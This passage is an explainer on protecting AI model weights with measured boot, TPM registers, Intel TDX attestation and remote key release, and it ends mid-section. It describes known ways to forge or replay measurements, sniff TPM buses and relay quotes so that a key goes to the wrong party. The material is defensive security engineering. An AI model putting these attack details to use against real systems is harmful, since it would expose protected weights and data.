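# Hardware Roots of Trust for AI Systems: Measured Boot, GPU Attestation and Key Release

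## What a hardware root of trust must prove, and to whom

A hardware root of trust is a part of a computer, usually a chip or a block inside one, that everyone has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. Remote attestation relies on this part. The computer records the software it has started, the hardware signs that record with a key it holds, and someone elsewhere examines the signed record before handing over anything valuable. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give examples from banking to power grids in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of remote attestation. In one example, a company releases the key to a machine-learning model only to a device that has passed the check.

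A developer that has trained a large model may want a hosting firm to run it. In this example, the firm's server has several NVIDIA GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic, and an Intel processor with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines). The developer sends the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, in encrypted form and keeps the key. But the hosting firm owns the server, so its staff can reboot it, swap its disks or install another operating system, and an intruder with their passwords can do much of the same. The model can't run until the server has the key, so before releasing it, the developer wants to know exactly what software will receive it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes almost this arrangement.

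### What each party wants hidden

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a useful account of who hides what from whom among the model owner, the data owner and the host. The model owner, here the developer, wants to keep the weights and the architecture from the other two. The data owner, a customer who sends prompts, wants to keep the prompts and the answers from the other two, including the developer. The host wants to run the service while assuring the others that it can see neither the weights nor the data, presumably because they wouldn't bring it the work otherwise. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds that the model provider gets no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs.

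Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but inference multiplies the weights by the inputs, and the hardware needs both unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was not mature enough for inference at this scale when Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a given model produced a given output, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. The weights and prompts therefore have to sit unencrypted somewhere, and the practical aim is to make that place small and closed to the host.

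A system can aim to hide the weights, the prompts, or both. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, August 2026) describes a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that was designed to protect both Google's weights and a confidential set of test questions.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length (384 bits for SHA-384, a common choice). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a file's exact contents. In this field, a measurement is the hash of code or configuration, taken before the machine uses it.

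Signatures depend on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data, but not that the data is true. The same kind of key pair can also keep messages secret, because anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the private key can decrypt it.

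A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain chip or organisation. Intel and NVIDIA certify the keys in their chips, generally through one or more intermediate keys, and a checker follows this chain of signatures up to a root key that it already holds. The developer therefore doesn't need to keep a list of every chip. The chain shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is or who has it, so a stolen chip would also have a valid chain.

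A nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party sends and expects to find in the signed reply. Without it, the hosting firm could save a good reply on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send Monday's reply again. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce shows that the signing happened after the checker generated the number, but not when the machine collected the values it signed. For example, a server that booted in March can produce a fresh signature in June over measurements from March.

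### Confidential virtual machines

A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages the sharing, can normally read everything inside each VM. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the hypervisor and the host's operating system from reading it. Much of the literature calls this a "trusted execution environment" or "enclave", terms that also cover smaller protected areas. MIRI notes that Intel's older SGX needed purpose-built software and had little memory. A confidential VM runs ordinary programs more or less unchanged, but it puts a whole operating system inside the protected area, and a flaw in any part of that system may expose the weights.

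The GPU must also be inside the trust boundary. In 2025 this was the weak spot in the design Anthropic was exploring. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small trusted loader, running in its own VM, that decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. Because ways of sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established, the company said it would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs provide more of this protection in hardware. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU boots into a confidential state, and encryption covers both its link to the processor and the links between GPUs. The slowdown looks tolerable, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports inference overhead under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter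 Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The developer cannot tell from any of this what is inside the VM. The host's software creates the VM, so the host can start any image, including one that copies the weights to a disk, and the processor will encrypt that image's memory too. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting properties of large models, makes the same assumption about its attacker and concludes that nobody should trust a TDX virtual machine until it has produced signed evidence. The GPU also starts outside the boundary, and the VM has to check the GPU's evidence before using it.

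### Secure boot and measured boot

Two mechanisms deal with what a machine runs as it starts, and people often confuse them.

Secure boot blocks unapproved software from running at startup. The firmware checks each piece of boot software against an allow list and a deny list of certificates and hashes before running it. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, explains that software is blocked if it is on the deny list or on neither list.

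In measured boot, the machine hashes each component as it loads and adds the hash to a register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. These registers are often in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip or its virtual equivalent that stores and signs measurements. Measured boot does not stop bad code from running. Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* explains that it does not halt on an error because the check comes after the system is up. Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* describes a machine that uses both signature checks and measured boot. A bad signature stops the boot, while a measurement that differs from the stored baseline raises an alert.

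Measured boot matters more to the developer than secure boot, which enforces the choices of whoever controls the machine's lists. Here that is the party the developer has decided not to trust. The NSA adds that secure boot cannot attest its own state to an outsider. A TPM records the secure boot settings in one register, but the developer learns of them only if the evidence includes that register and somebody checks it. TPM attestation also works with secure boot switched off, which the NSA says some administrators don't realise. The machine's own status display can also be wrong. On computers infected with BlackLotus, malware that subverted the Windows boot process, secure boot appeared active and enforcing after it had stopped working. Secure boot is still worth having inside the VM image because it limits what can run there, but the developer needs the measurements to know that it was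 on.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues name the participants. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and reference values (measurements that someone approved in advance), then signs a result. The relying party acts on the result.

In the example, the attester is the confidential VM together with its GPUs. The processor and each GPU sign their own evidence with keys that different manufacturers have certified, so a verifier that checks only the processor misses the GPUs, which will hold most of the weights. The relying party is the key broker, the service that passes the key to the VM. The developer can run its own verifier or use someone else's. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells an encrypted inference service, uses Intel Trust Authority as its verifier, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing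 Primer*.

The key broker can check the evidence itself, but each vendor uses a different evidence format. With a separate verifier, which may run on the same machine, the broker has only one signature to check. However, if the verifier makes a mistake, the broker will rely on it.

The customer can also be a relying party. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the customer's software checks the VM's evidence and then encrypts the prompt with a public key from that evidence, so that only that VM can read the prompt. The developer and the customer look at the same evidence for different reasons, and they may reasonably disagree about which images to accept. A customer who cannot inspect the workload may still get privacy, but has to rely on the developer's assurance of it.

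Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, "a choice one makes about another system", from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. Attestation supplies information about trustworthiness, but the developer still decides, by writing the policy, whether to trust the system.

### A measurement identifies software and does not show that it is safe

A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded the exact bytes somebody approved. An inference server can have a stable hash even if a crafted prompt can take control of it or it writes every prompt to a log. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against either problem, or against a malicious image from the model provider. If the developer withdraws an image after finding a vulnerability but forgets to remove its measurement from the policy, whoever controls the host can boot the old image, pass attestation, receive the key and then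 exploit the vulnerability. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

Before anyone can call the image safe, someone must also read the source code, and someone must show that the image was built from it. If a single party controls the build, others can't be sure of that second point. If the developer builds the image, the customer can't rule out an added function that reveals prompts, and if the host builds it, the developer can't rule out one that reveals the weights. This is probably why Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack behind its encrypted service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that the aim is to let independent auditors confirm that the stack doesn't log, export or leak data, which they couldn't learn from a hash.

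### Whom the parties still have to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the host's software and administrators with trust in a few other parties.

| Party | What the others rely on it for | What happens if it fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers (Intel, NVIDIA) | Isolation that works, signing keys that stay secret, certificates for genuine chips only | Someone reads the weights or forges evidence, and the later checks still pass |
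| Image builder | An image that matches its source and has no leaks or known holes | Every measurement matches and the data leaks anyway |
| Verifier | Correct checking against current reference values | A bad machine gets a good result |
| Key holder | Release of the key only on a good result, and control over who can edit the policy | Whoever edits the policy can decrypt the model without touching the hardware |
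| Hosting firm | Keeping the server running and physically guarded | The service stops, or someone attacks the chips by hand |

The same company can appear in two rows. Intel runs the verifier that Cohere uses, and where the confidential VM uses TDX, Intel also made the processor being verified. Cohere calls the verifier independent, and it is independent of Cohere and the cloud operator, but in that case it is not independent of the processor's maker.

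The developer can do without trusting the host's software and administrators, but still depends on the host's physical security to keep attackers away from the server. Some designers would dispute the last row. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists infrastructure providers among the parties its system does not trust. But the paper excludes side-channel leakage (secrets inferred from timing, power use and the like) beyond what the chip vendors' own threat models cover, and NVIDIA's model excludes side channels and physical attack altogether.

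Vendors sometimes cover this gap with the word "tamper-proof". RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, writes that the engineers who build such devices regard tamper-proof as "merely an aspiration". They speak instead of resisting tampering, detecting it, responding to it (by erasing keys, for instance) and leaving evidence of it. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes even the HSM, the device that will hold the developer's key, as "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant". An attacker can't open a tamper-evident device without leaving a permanent mark, but the mark helps only if somebody inspects the device, and the developer isn't on site to do that.

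### The procedure in order

1. The developer encrypts the weights and places the key under the control of an HSM.
2. The builder produces the VM image, and the developer approves its measurements as reference values.
3. The hosting firm starts the image as a confidential VM, and TDX records a hash of its initial contents.
4. Each stage of the boot measures the next and adds the hash to a TPM or TDX register.
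5. The VM authenticates each GPU through SPDM, a protocol for identifying devices and agreeing session keys.
6. The VM and the GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, in the link hardware or in software.
7. The verifier sends a nonce.
8. The VM returns its quote (the signed register values), the GPU evidence, the nonce and a fresh public key.
9. The verifier checks signatures, certificates, nonce and measurements, and signs a result.
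10. The key broker checks the result against the developer's policy and has the HSM encrypt the weights' key to the VM's public key.
11. The VM decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPUs over the protected link.

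## Recording the boot sequence in a TPM

A TPM cannot read the computer's memory. It only answers commands from software, so the code running at each stage of the boot has to do the measuring. When a server powers on, the processor starts at a fixed place in the firmware, the software stored on the motherboard. This first code sends the TPM a value identifying itself, hashes the next piece of code, and sends that hash too before handing over control. The firmware then measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel can measure programs.

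Measuring code before it runs protects the record. The firmware records a malicious boot loader's hash before starting it. The boot loader can then send false hashes for everything it loads, but it can't remove its own. The first piece of code is the weak point, because there is usually no earlier code to measure it. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Version 1.06 Revision 52*, from the industry body that writes the TPM standards, therefore requires that only the manufacturer can change that code.

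### The extend operation

A TPM keeps measurements in its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), and typically has 24 of them. Most PCRs return to their starting value only when the machine restarts, and until then the one way to change them is to extend them. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines the operation as:

new PCR = H(old PCR || digest)

Here H is a hash function, the digest is the new measurement, and || joins two strings end to end. After three measurements d1, d2 and d3, a register that started at zero holds H(H(H(0 || d1) || d2) || d3). The register stays the size of a single hash, however many measurements follow.

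A toy version can be worked by hand. Let E(r, m) = (7r + m) mod 101, where r is the register's old value and m is the measurement. The register starts at 0.

| Measurements sent | Register after each | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 45, 30 | 12, 28, **24** | The approved boot |
| 12, 30, 45 | 12, 13, **35** | Same items, last two swapped |
| 12, 46, 30 | 12, 29, **31** | Second item changed by one |
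| 12, 46, 23 | 12, 29, **24** | Second item changed, last one forged to compensate |

The final value depends on every item and on their order, because each step works on the result of all the earlier ones. In the last row, an attacker who has changed 45 to 46 gets back to 24 by reporting 23 as the last item. The 23 is easy to find because 7 × 29 leaves remainder 1 and 1 + 23 = 24. With SHA-256, there is no known way to solve for the missing item, so the attacker would have to try about 2^256 values, which is infeasible.

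The register commits only to the digests that the TPM received. If compromised firmware runs version 46 but reports 45, the calculation still gives the expected value of 24, which doesn't reveal the false report.

### What each register records

The firmware profile specifies how PCRs 0 to 7 are used and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. For Linux, the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how common components use them. It describes existing practice and is not binding.

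| PCR | What goes into it | What typically changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code from the machine's maker | Firmware update |
| 1 | Hardware and firmware configuration | New processor or memory |
| 2, 3 | Code and settings of add-in drivers, such as those on expansion cards | New or updated card |
| 4 | Boot loader code and boot attempts | Boot loader update |
| 5 | Boot loader settings and partition table | Adding or removing a partition |
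| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | Depends on the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure boot state and its certificate lists | Switching secure boot on or off, new certificates |
| 8, 9 | Commands run and files read by the boot loader GRUB, including the kernel | New kernel or settings |
| 10 | Files measured by the kernel while running (Linux's IMA feature) | Running different programs |
| 11 | Unified kernel image (kernel and startup files in one file), then markers for each boot phase | New image; also changes during boot |
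| 12, 13 | Kernel command line, credentials, system extensions | New settings or extensions |
| 14 | Extra certificates accepted by shim, a small first-stage loader | Enrolling a certificate |
| 15 | Machine ID, file systems, optionally the disk key | Different machine or disk |

PCR 16 is for debugging and PCR 23 is for applications. PCRs 17 to 22 are for the dynamic root of trust, which lets some processors start a new chain of measurements without a reboot (TianoCore, *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*).

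The boot path determines which of the higher registers hold measurements. Booting through GRUB fills registers 8 and 9. systemd, the software that starts services on most Linux systems, by default makes its later measurements only if the machine booted through systemd's own loader stub. A developer who writes a policy around PCR 11 and then switches boot loaders may find the register empty.

PCR 4 identifies the boot loader's code, while PCR 7 reflects the secure boot settings and the keys they accept. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, two different images signed with the same key, under the same key hierarchy, give the same PCR 7 value. Checking only PCR 7 makes updates easy, but it also accepts an old image with a known vulnerability unless that image is on the deny list.

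Cloud operators also depart from the standard. Google leaves the firmware binary out of PCR 0 because every new VM starts with the latest firmware and a full measurement would change too often. PCR 0 records a firmware version number and a code for the confidential-computing technology in use (3 means Intel TDX), so it does not identify the exact firmware binary.

Before the operating system takes over, the firmware extends a fixed separator value into PCRs 0 to 7 to mark where its measurements end. If it fails to measure one of its components, it must extend a different fixed value into all eight, so that none of them can match its value from a good boot.

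### Hash banks

A TPM can keep several sets of PCRs, called banks, one for each hash algorithm. Google's virtual TPM has three, for SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384. An extend command carries a separate digest for each bank it updates and leaves the others unchanged. The firmware profile requires firmware to extend every active bank.

According to Google's *CVE-2021-42299*, older firmware on Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 extended only the SHA-1 bank, even when the SHA-256 bank was active. An attacker could boot an unmeasured operating system, fill the untouched SHA-256 bank with a healthy machine's measurements and obtain a false attestation. The verifier would accept it because the signature was genuine and the values matched the expected ones. Developers therefore need to know that the firmware extends the bank named in the policy, and should disable unused banks.

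### Replaying the event log

A final PCR value is a single number, so a verifier can't tell from a wrong value which item changed. The measuring software therefore also writes an event log that records each measurement's register number, digest and description. The verifier replays the log by extending each register's starting value with its logged digests in order, then compares the result with the signed value. In the toy example, a log of 12, 45, 30 replays to 24. If the signed register holds 31, something is wrong with the log. If the values match, the verifier can judge the entries one by one.

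The log can sit in ordinary memory without a signature because changing any digest in it would stop the log from matching the register. Some of the log's descriptions aren't protected this way. For a boot loader, the register covers the program's hash but not the entry's record of where the program came from, so a verifier should identify code by its digest.

Linux kernel developers have disagreed on their mailing list about whether a log is always necessary. They were discussing a proposal by Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, to let programs extend the runtime registers of confidential VMs (RTMRs, in TDX's case). James Bottomley called the interface unusable without a log, because anyone trying to explain a register value would have to guess the order of events. Ten known events can occur in 3,628,800 different orders. Cedric Xing replied that a boot sequence is static, so a checker can compare the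 registers with known good values and ignore the log. Bottomley answered that boot measurements aren't static, and that Keylime, an open-source attestation project, had learned early on that it had to read the log. Bottomley seems to be right about physical servers. Xing's approach is more plausible for a developer who ships one fixed VM image and controls nearly everything that boots in it.

A log that disagrees with the registers may mean tampering, but there are duller causes:

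- The firmware may record events after the operating system has fetched the log. It puts them in a second table, and Linux has to join the two and skip the duplicates, as the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* describes.
- Some entries, including the first, are informational, and the firmware never extends them. A verifier that replays them gets a wrong value.
- PCR 0 doesn't always start at zero. On some machines its starting value encodes how the TPM was started, which the log records in a special entry.
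- Two programs may extend a register at the same moment and write their entries in the opposite order.

Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, adds that boot loaders write to the same log, so if replaying the log doesn't reproduce a PCR's value, the firmware isn't necessarily at fault. The developer should still withhold the key until someone has found the cause, because a bug and an attack look the same from outside.

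### Quotes

To get a quote, the requester sends the TPM a list of PCRs and the verifier's nonce. The TPM joins the selected values, hashes them, and signs that hash together with the list, the nonce, its clock, its firmware version and a count of its resets.

TPM 1.2 returned the PCR values along with the signature. TPM 2.0 returns a hash of the values instead, because with several banks the values might not fit in the response. The machine sends the values and the log separately, and the verifier recomputes the hash. A PCR can change between the quote and the reading, causing intermittent mismatches. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the PCRs before and after the quote, or checking the quote locally and repeating it until it matches.

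A quote can omit registers that the verifier needs to check. If the requester selects a PCR that does not exist in the chosen bank, the TPM drops it from the list without reporting an error. The hosting firm could also request a quote over only the registers whose values would pass. The verifier has to read the signed list and reject a quote that omits a register required by the policy.

### Endorsement and attestation keys

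A valid signature is meaningful only if the signing key is inside a real TPM. Each TPM derives an endorsement key from a secret seed, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for that key. Because the endorsement key identifies a single chip, using it everywhere would let outsiders link all of that chip's activity. The TPM therefore signs quotes with a separate attestation key, and an owner can create several of these.

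An attestation key signs only hashes that the TPM computed. The TPM begins every statement about its own state with a fixed marker, and the key can't be used to sign outside data that begins with that marker. Malicious software therefore can't get a fake quote signed with this key, provided the verifier also checks that the quote begins with the marker.

A certification service links the two keys by a challenge:

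1. The machine sends the endorsement certificate and a description of the new attestation key.
2. The service checks the certificate and encrypts a secret so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and only if the described attestation key is in the same TPM.
3. The TPM recovers the secret and the machine returns it.
4. The service issues a certificate for the attestation key.

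A verifier that accepts any public key will accept quotes from an ordinary program imitating a TPM. To link the TPM to a particular machine, the verifier also needs a platform certificate from the machine's manufacturer.

### Sealing a secret to PCR values

A TPM can also check its PCRs without a remote party. Sealing encrypts a secret so that the TPM releases it only while selected PCRs hold specified values. Disk encryption often protects its key this way. If someone boots different software, the PCR values differ and the TPM does not release the key.

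A routine firmware update also changes PCR 0, so the TPM withholds the disk key and the server stops at a recovery prompt. Administrators can calculate the new values in advance and reseal the secret before rebooting. They can also seal it to a public key, so that the TPM accepts any PCR values signed with the matching private key. Updates then need only a new signature, but whoever holds the signing key decides which software gets the secret. The UAPI Group recommends PCR 11 for tying a secret to a kernel image because its values are easy to calculate in advance.

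Once a server has sealed a copy of the model's key under fixed PCR values, the developer can't withdraw approval remotely, as it could with remote release. An approved image will still be able to unseal the key after someone discovers a vulnerability in that image.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, connected to the main processor by a slow bus. A firmware TPM runs as protected code on or close to the main processor (Intel calls its version PTT). A virtual TPM is a program that gives a VM the same commands and registers.

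For the first two, a hardware manufacturer can certify the endorsement key. A virtual TPM has no hardware manufacturer, so the operator of the virtualisation software usually creates the key and vouches for it. Google Cloud describes the virtual TPM measurements of its confidential VMs as "software-attested instead of hardware". If the hosting firm runs the virtual TPM outside the confidential VM, its staff could make it sign any values they like. The developer therefore needs evidence signed by the processor. The developer can use that evidence in place of the virtual TPM's, or use it to verify the code and public key of a virtual TPM running inside the protected memory.

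Virtual TPMs can also have ordinary software bugs. Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* describes two memory errors, one in reading and one in writing, that affected the virtual TPMs of several virtualisation products and some hardware TPMs.

### Code that runs unmeasured

The TPM's registers record only code that has been measured. Some boot programs load further code that was not available to the firmware when it measured them, and the firmware profile leaves those programs to measure that code. If the firmware fails to start the TPM, later code might start it and record a false history, so the profile calls for the firmware to cut off access to the TPM or stop the boot. After the boot, programs go unmeasured unless the kernel measures them, so an intruder may break into a running server without changing anything that a quote covers.

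*faulTPM* (2023) describes two ways Han and colleagues found to reset and forge PCR values when a computer sleeps and wakes. One exploited an ambiguity in the TPM 2.0 specification, and the other exploited a bug in tboot, a program that performs measured launches on Intel processors.

### Exposed buses on discrete chips

Data passing between the processor and a discrete TPM crosses wires on the motherboard. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* reports a February 2024 demonstration in which a researcher read the key for BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, off the bus of a recent Lenovo laptop. Dell responded to similar research by noting that the technique is not specific to its computers and needs physical access.

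An attacker with access to the bus can also interfere with the measurements. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* warns that an attacker could replace measurements in transit, or reset the TPM without resetting the rest of the machine and then send it a new set. *Not Discrete Enough* (2026) demonstrates the reset attack on a TPM 2.0, more than 20 years after researchers first showed it on a TPM 1.1. An attacker who had brief physical access and could boot another system was able to replay the measurements of a healthy boot and unseal a disk key.

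Linux 6.10 added encryption and integrity checks for TPM traffic, as Phoronix's *Linux 6.10 Adding TPM Bus Encryption & Integrity Protection* reports. The session keys depend on a random seed that changes whenever the TPM resets, so resetting the TPM while the kernel is running causes errors. LinuxSecurity notes that Linux 6.12 lets administrators turn off the integrity protection for PCRs because it slows the system down. These protections do little against an attacker who boots a different system, and *Not Discrete Enough* argues that bus protection guards only against passive eavesdropping. The paper recommends a TPM inside the processor chip, or a PIN in addition to measured boot. A PIN helps little in a hosting firm's data centre, because one of the firm's employees would be typing it.

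According to the kernel documentation, most hardened environments still require a discrete chip. For a server in someone else's building, the case for an internal TPM looks stronger, though internal ones have been broken too. *faulTPM* extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPMs. It cites earlier work by Moghimi and colleagues, who found timing leaks during signing in an Intel firmware TPM and a discrete STMicroelectronics chip. Intel and STMicroelectronics have fixed those leaks with updates.

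A replayed boot is worse for remote attestation than a stolen disk key, because the quote that follows has a genuine signature and a fresh nonce. The TPM's reset count goes up, but it also goes up at every ordinary reboot, so an increase alone does not reveal the replay.

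## Measuring a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX

The TDX module measures a confidential VM without a TPM. Intel signs the module, which runs in a special processor mode between the host's hypervisor and the VM. The hypervisor must call the module to build, run or destroy the VM. Intel publishes the module's source code, but *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) points out that users still have to trust that the signed version matches the code they reviewed.

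Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain (TD). For each one, the TDX module keeps MRTD, a hash of the VM's initial memory, which does not change after launch. It also keeps four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software in the VM extends during boot. Calls to the module have names that start with TDH if they come from the host and TDG if they come from the guest VM.

### How the host's calls build MRTD

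A host creates a VM by copying its first pages of memory into place, and MRTD is a SHA-384 hash of that process. Intel (2025) sets out the calls in the *TDX Module Base Architecture Specification*:

1. `TDH.MNG.INIT` fixes the VM's settings and starts the hash.
2. `TDH.MEM.PAGE.ADD` puts one page of 4,096 bytes into the VM's private memory and adds the page's address to the hash.
3. `TDH.MR.EXTEND` adds the page's contents to the hash in pieces of 256 bytes, each with its address.
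4. `TDH.MR.FINALIZE` completes the hash. After that, the calls that add and measure initial pages fail.

A 2 MB firmware image comes to 512 pages and 8,192 pieces. The host makes the calls to add and measure pages, but the module hashes the memory it has loaded, so the host can't load one image and report another. The module also hashes the name of each call, so adding a page and measuring one are recorded differently.

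MRTD therefore depends on the order of the calls as well as on the firmware. If one host measures each page right after adding it and another adds all the pages before measuring any, the same firmware file will produce two different MRTDs. A developer who calculates the reference value from a firmware file has to use the same call order as the host's software. If MRTD changes after the hosting firm upgrades its hypervisor, a change in call order may be the only cause.

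The host can also add a page without measuring its contents. Intel allows this for pages that the VM's own code will wipe before using. If the host skips measuring a page that the approved build measured, the missing calls will change the hash. But the host can put anything in a page that the approved build also left unmeasured, so the VM's safety depends on the firmware not relying on that page's initial contents.

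MRTD does not cover some launch settings, which appear as separate fields in the evidence. The important one is the debug setting, which lets the host modify the VM's state and memory. A VM in debug mode can have the same MRTD as one in normal mode, so a verifier that compares only the measurements could send the model's key to a VM whose memory the host can access.

### What goes into the runtime registers

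On Google's confidential VMs, MRTD covers only the virtual firmware. The boot loader, the kernel and the inference server come from a disk that the host supplies later. The hosting firm could start the approved firmware, get the right MRTD, and attach a disk with its own kernel, so the developer needs the RTMRs as well. The RTMRs start at zero. Only software inside the VM can call `TDG.MR.RTMR.EXTEND`, which updates them by the same formula as a PCR, always with SHA-384.

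Intel expects firmware to use these registers to imitate a TPM, and the UEFI standard for PC firmware defines which PCRs map to each register. The register contents below follow Google Cloud's list.

| Register | What it normally records | Corresponding PCRs | In the developer's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware, as loaded at launch | 0 | The firmware that the hosting firm supplies |
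| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration: the host's description of the VM's memory and virtual hardware, secure boot settings | 1 and 7 | Memory layout, secure boot switched on |
| RTMR1 | Boot loader, such as shim and GRUB | 2 to 6 | The boot loader in the developer's image |
| RTMR2 | Kernel and its command line | 8 to 15 | The developer's kernel and startup options |
| RTMR3 | Whatever software in the VM submits | None | Container image and model-server configuration |

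The TDX registers don't always correspond exactly to the PCRs. MRTD covers the firmware binary, which Google leaves out of PCR 0. This gives the developer a stronger check, but they will have to approve a new value whenever Google changes the firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* mentions the firmware image under both MRTD and the RTMRs, so it's safer to read the event log of a real machine than to rely on a general description.

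TDX's four registers also give a verifier less choice about what to check than a TPM's 24. With a TPM, the verifier can ignore the partition table in PCR 5 and still check the boot loader in PCR 4. TDX combines both in RTMR1, so the verifier has to replay the event log and judge the entries separately.

TDX improves on the ordinary TPM arrangement, in which usually nothing measures the first piece of firmware. Cedric Xing, an Intel engineer, argued in a 2025 continuation of Ortiz's proposal that MRTD has the same role as this first code, except that the TDX module measures it.

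### Measuring the container and its configuration

By the time the kernel is running, MRTD and the first three RTMRs record the machine's software up to that point. The developer also wants to know which inference server will load the weights. Before starting the server's container, a small program in the VM extends RTMR3 with a hash of the container image and then with a hash of the server's configuration file. The configuration needs its own measurement because changing one line might turn on prompt logging without changing the container image.

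The measuring program must itself be measured into an earlier register, for example as part of the startup files that load with the kernel. Otherwise the hosting firm could replace it with a program that submits the approved hashes and runs a different container.

Another way to handle the configuration is to use MRCONFIGID, a 48-byte field that the host fills in before launch and nobody can change afterwards. The developer can have the hosting firm put the configuration's hash there. The module doesn't interpret the value, so the VM has to hash the configuration it receives, compare the result with the field, and stop if they differ. The verifier then checks one fixed value and needs no log for it. If the hosting firm enters a different hash, that hash will appear in the quote.

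### From local report to signed quote

The evidence starts as a report that only the same machine can check, and a second component turns it into a quote:

1. Software in the VM calls `TDG.MR.REPORT` and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing, called REPORTDATA.
2. The module puts together a report with MRTD, the RTMRs, the launch settings, the 64 bytes, and the versions of the processor's security updates and of the module itself. It includes a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key inside the processor.
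3. The VM asks the host to pass the report to the quoting enclave, a small program that SGX, Intel's older isolation technology, protects from the rest of the host.
4. The enclave has the processor check the code, then signs the report's contents. The result is the quote.

The host relays the report, but any change to the report would invalidate its message authentication code. The host can refuse to relay it, in which case the VM gets no quote and the developer does not release the key.

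The quoting enclave typically generates its signing key when it first starts. Another Intel enclave on the machine, the provisioning certification enclave, signs the public half of that key with a key that Intel has certified. A verifier can therefore follow the signatures from the quote to the quoting key, then to the machine's Intel-certified key, and finally to Intel's root certificate. Intel's base specification describes the quoting key as 384-bit ECDSA, while Intel's reference for its quoting library includes a 256-bit signature format. Verification software should read the key type from the quote instead of assuming one.

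The check can fail for harmless reasons. The secret key changes if the host updates the processor's microcode or the TDX module, or moves the VM to another machine, and a report made before the change then fails the check. The VM gets no warning of these events. Intel recommends generating a fresh report and trying again, perhaps three to five times. If requests still fail, someone should investigate.

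The report's SERVTD_HASH field identifies any service VMs attached to the developer's VM, and is zero if there are none. A service VM can read or write some of the management data of the VM it is attached to, and the host can attach one without that VM's approval. The only type Intel supports so far handles moving a VM between machines. A developer who doesn't need to move running VMs can require the field to be zero.

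The quote format is also changing. *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) proposes Linux support for a TDX module that produces quotes itself, without an SGX enclave. These quotes include all their certificates, so the machine no longer has to fetch one from an Intel service first. They use a different encoding and are larger than 8 KB, according to *configfs tsm report* in the Linux kernel documentation. Verifiers that expect the older format can't read them.

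### What to put in the 64 bytes

The module copies REPORTDATA into the report without interpreting it, so the VM's software and the verifier must agree on what it means. The usual suggestion, including in Linux kernel documentation, is a nonce from the attestation service, but a nonce alone is not enough for releasing a model's key.

Suppose the hosting firm runs the approved VM and an ordinary program beside it. The program receives the developer's nonce, passes it to the VM, and gets back a genuine, fresh quote. It then sends the verifier that quote with its own public key. The signature, nonce and measurements are correct, so the key broker encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key, and the hosting firm, which controls the program, can decrypt it.

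To prevent this, the VM can generate a key pair in its private memory after booting and set:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label || nonce || public key)

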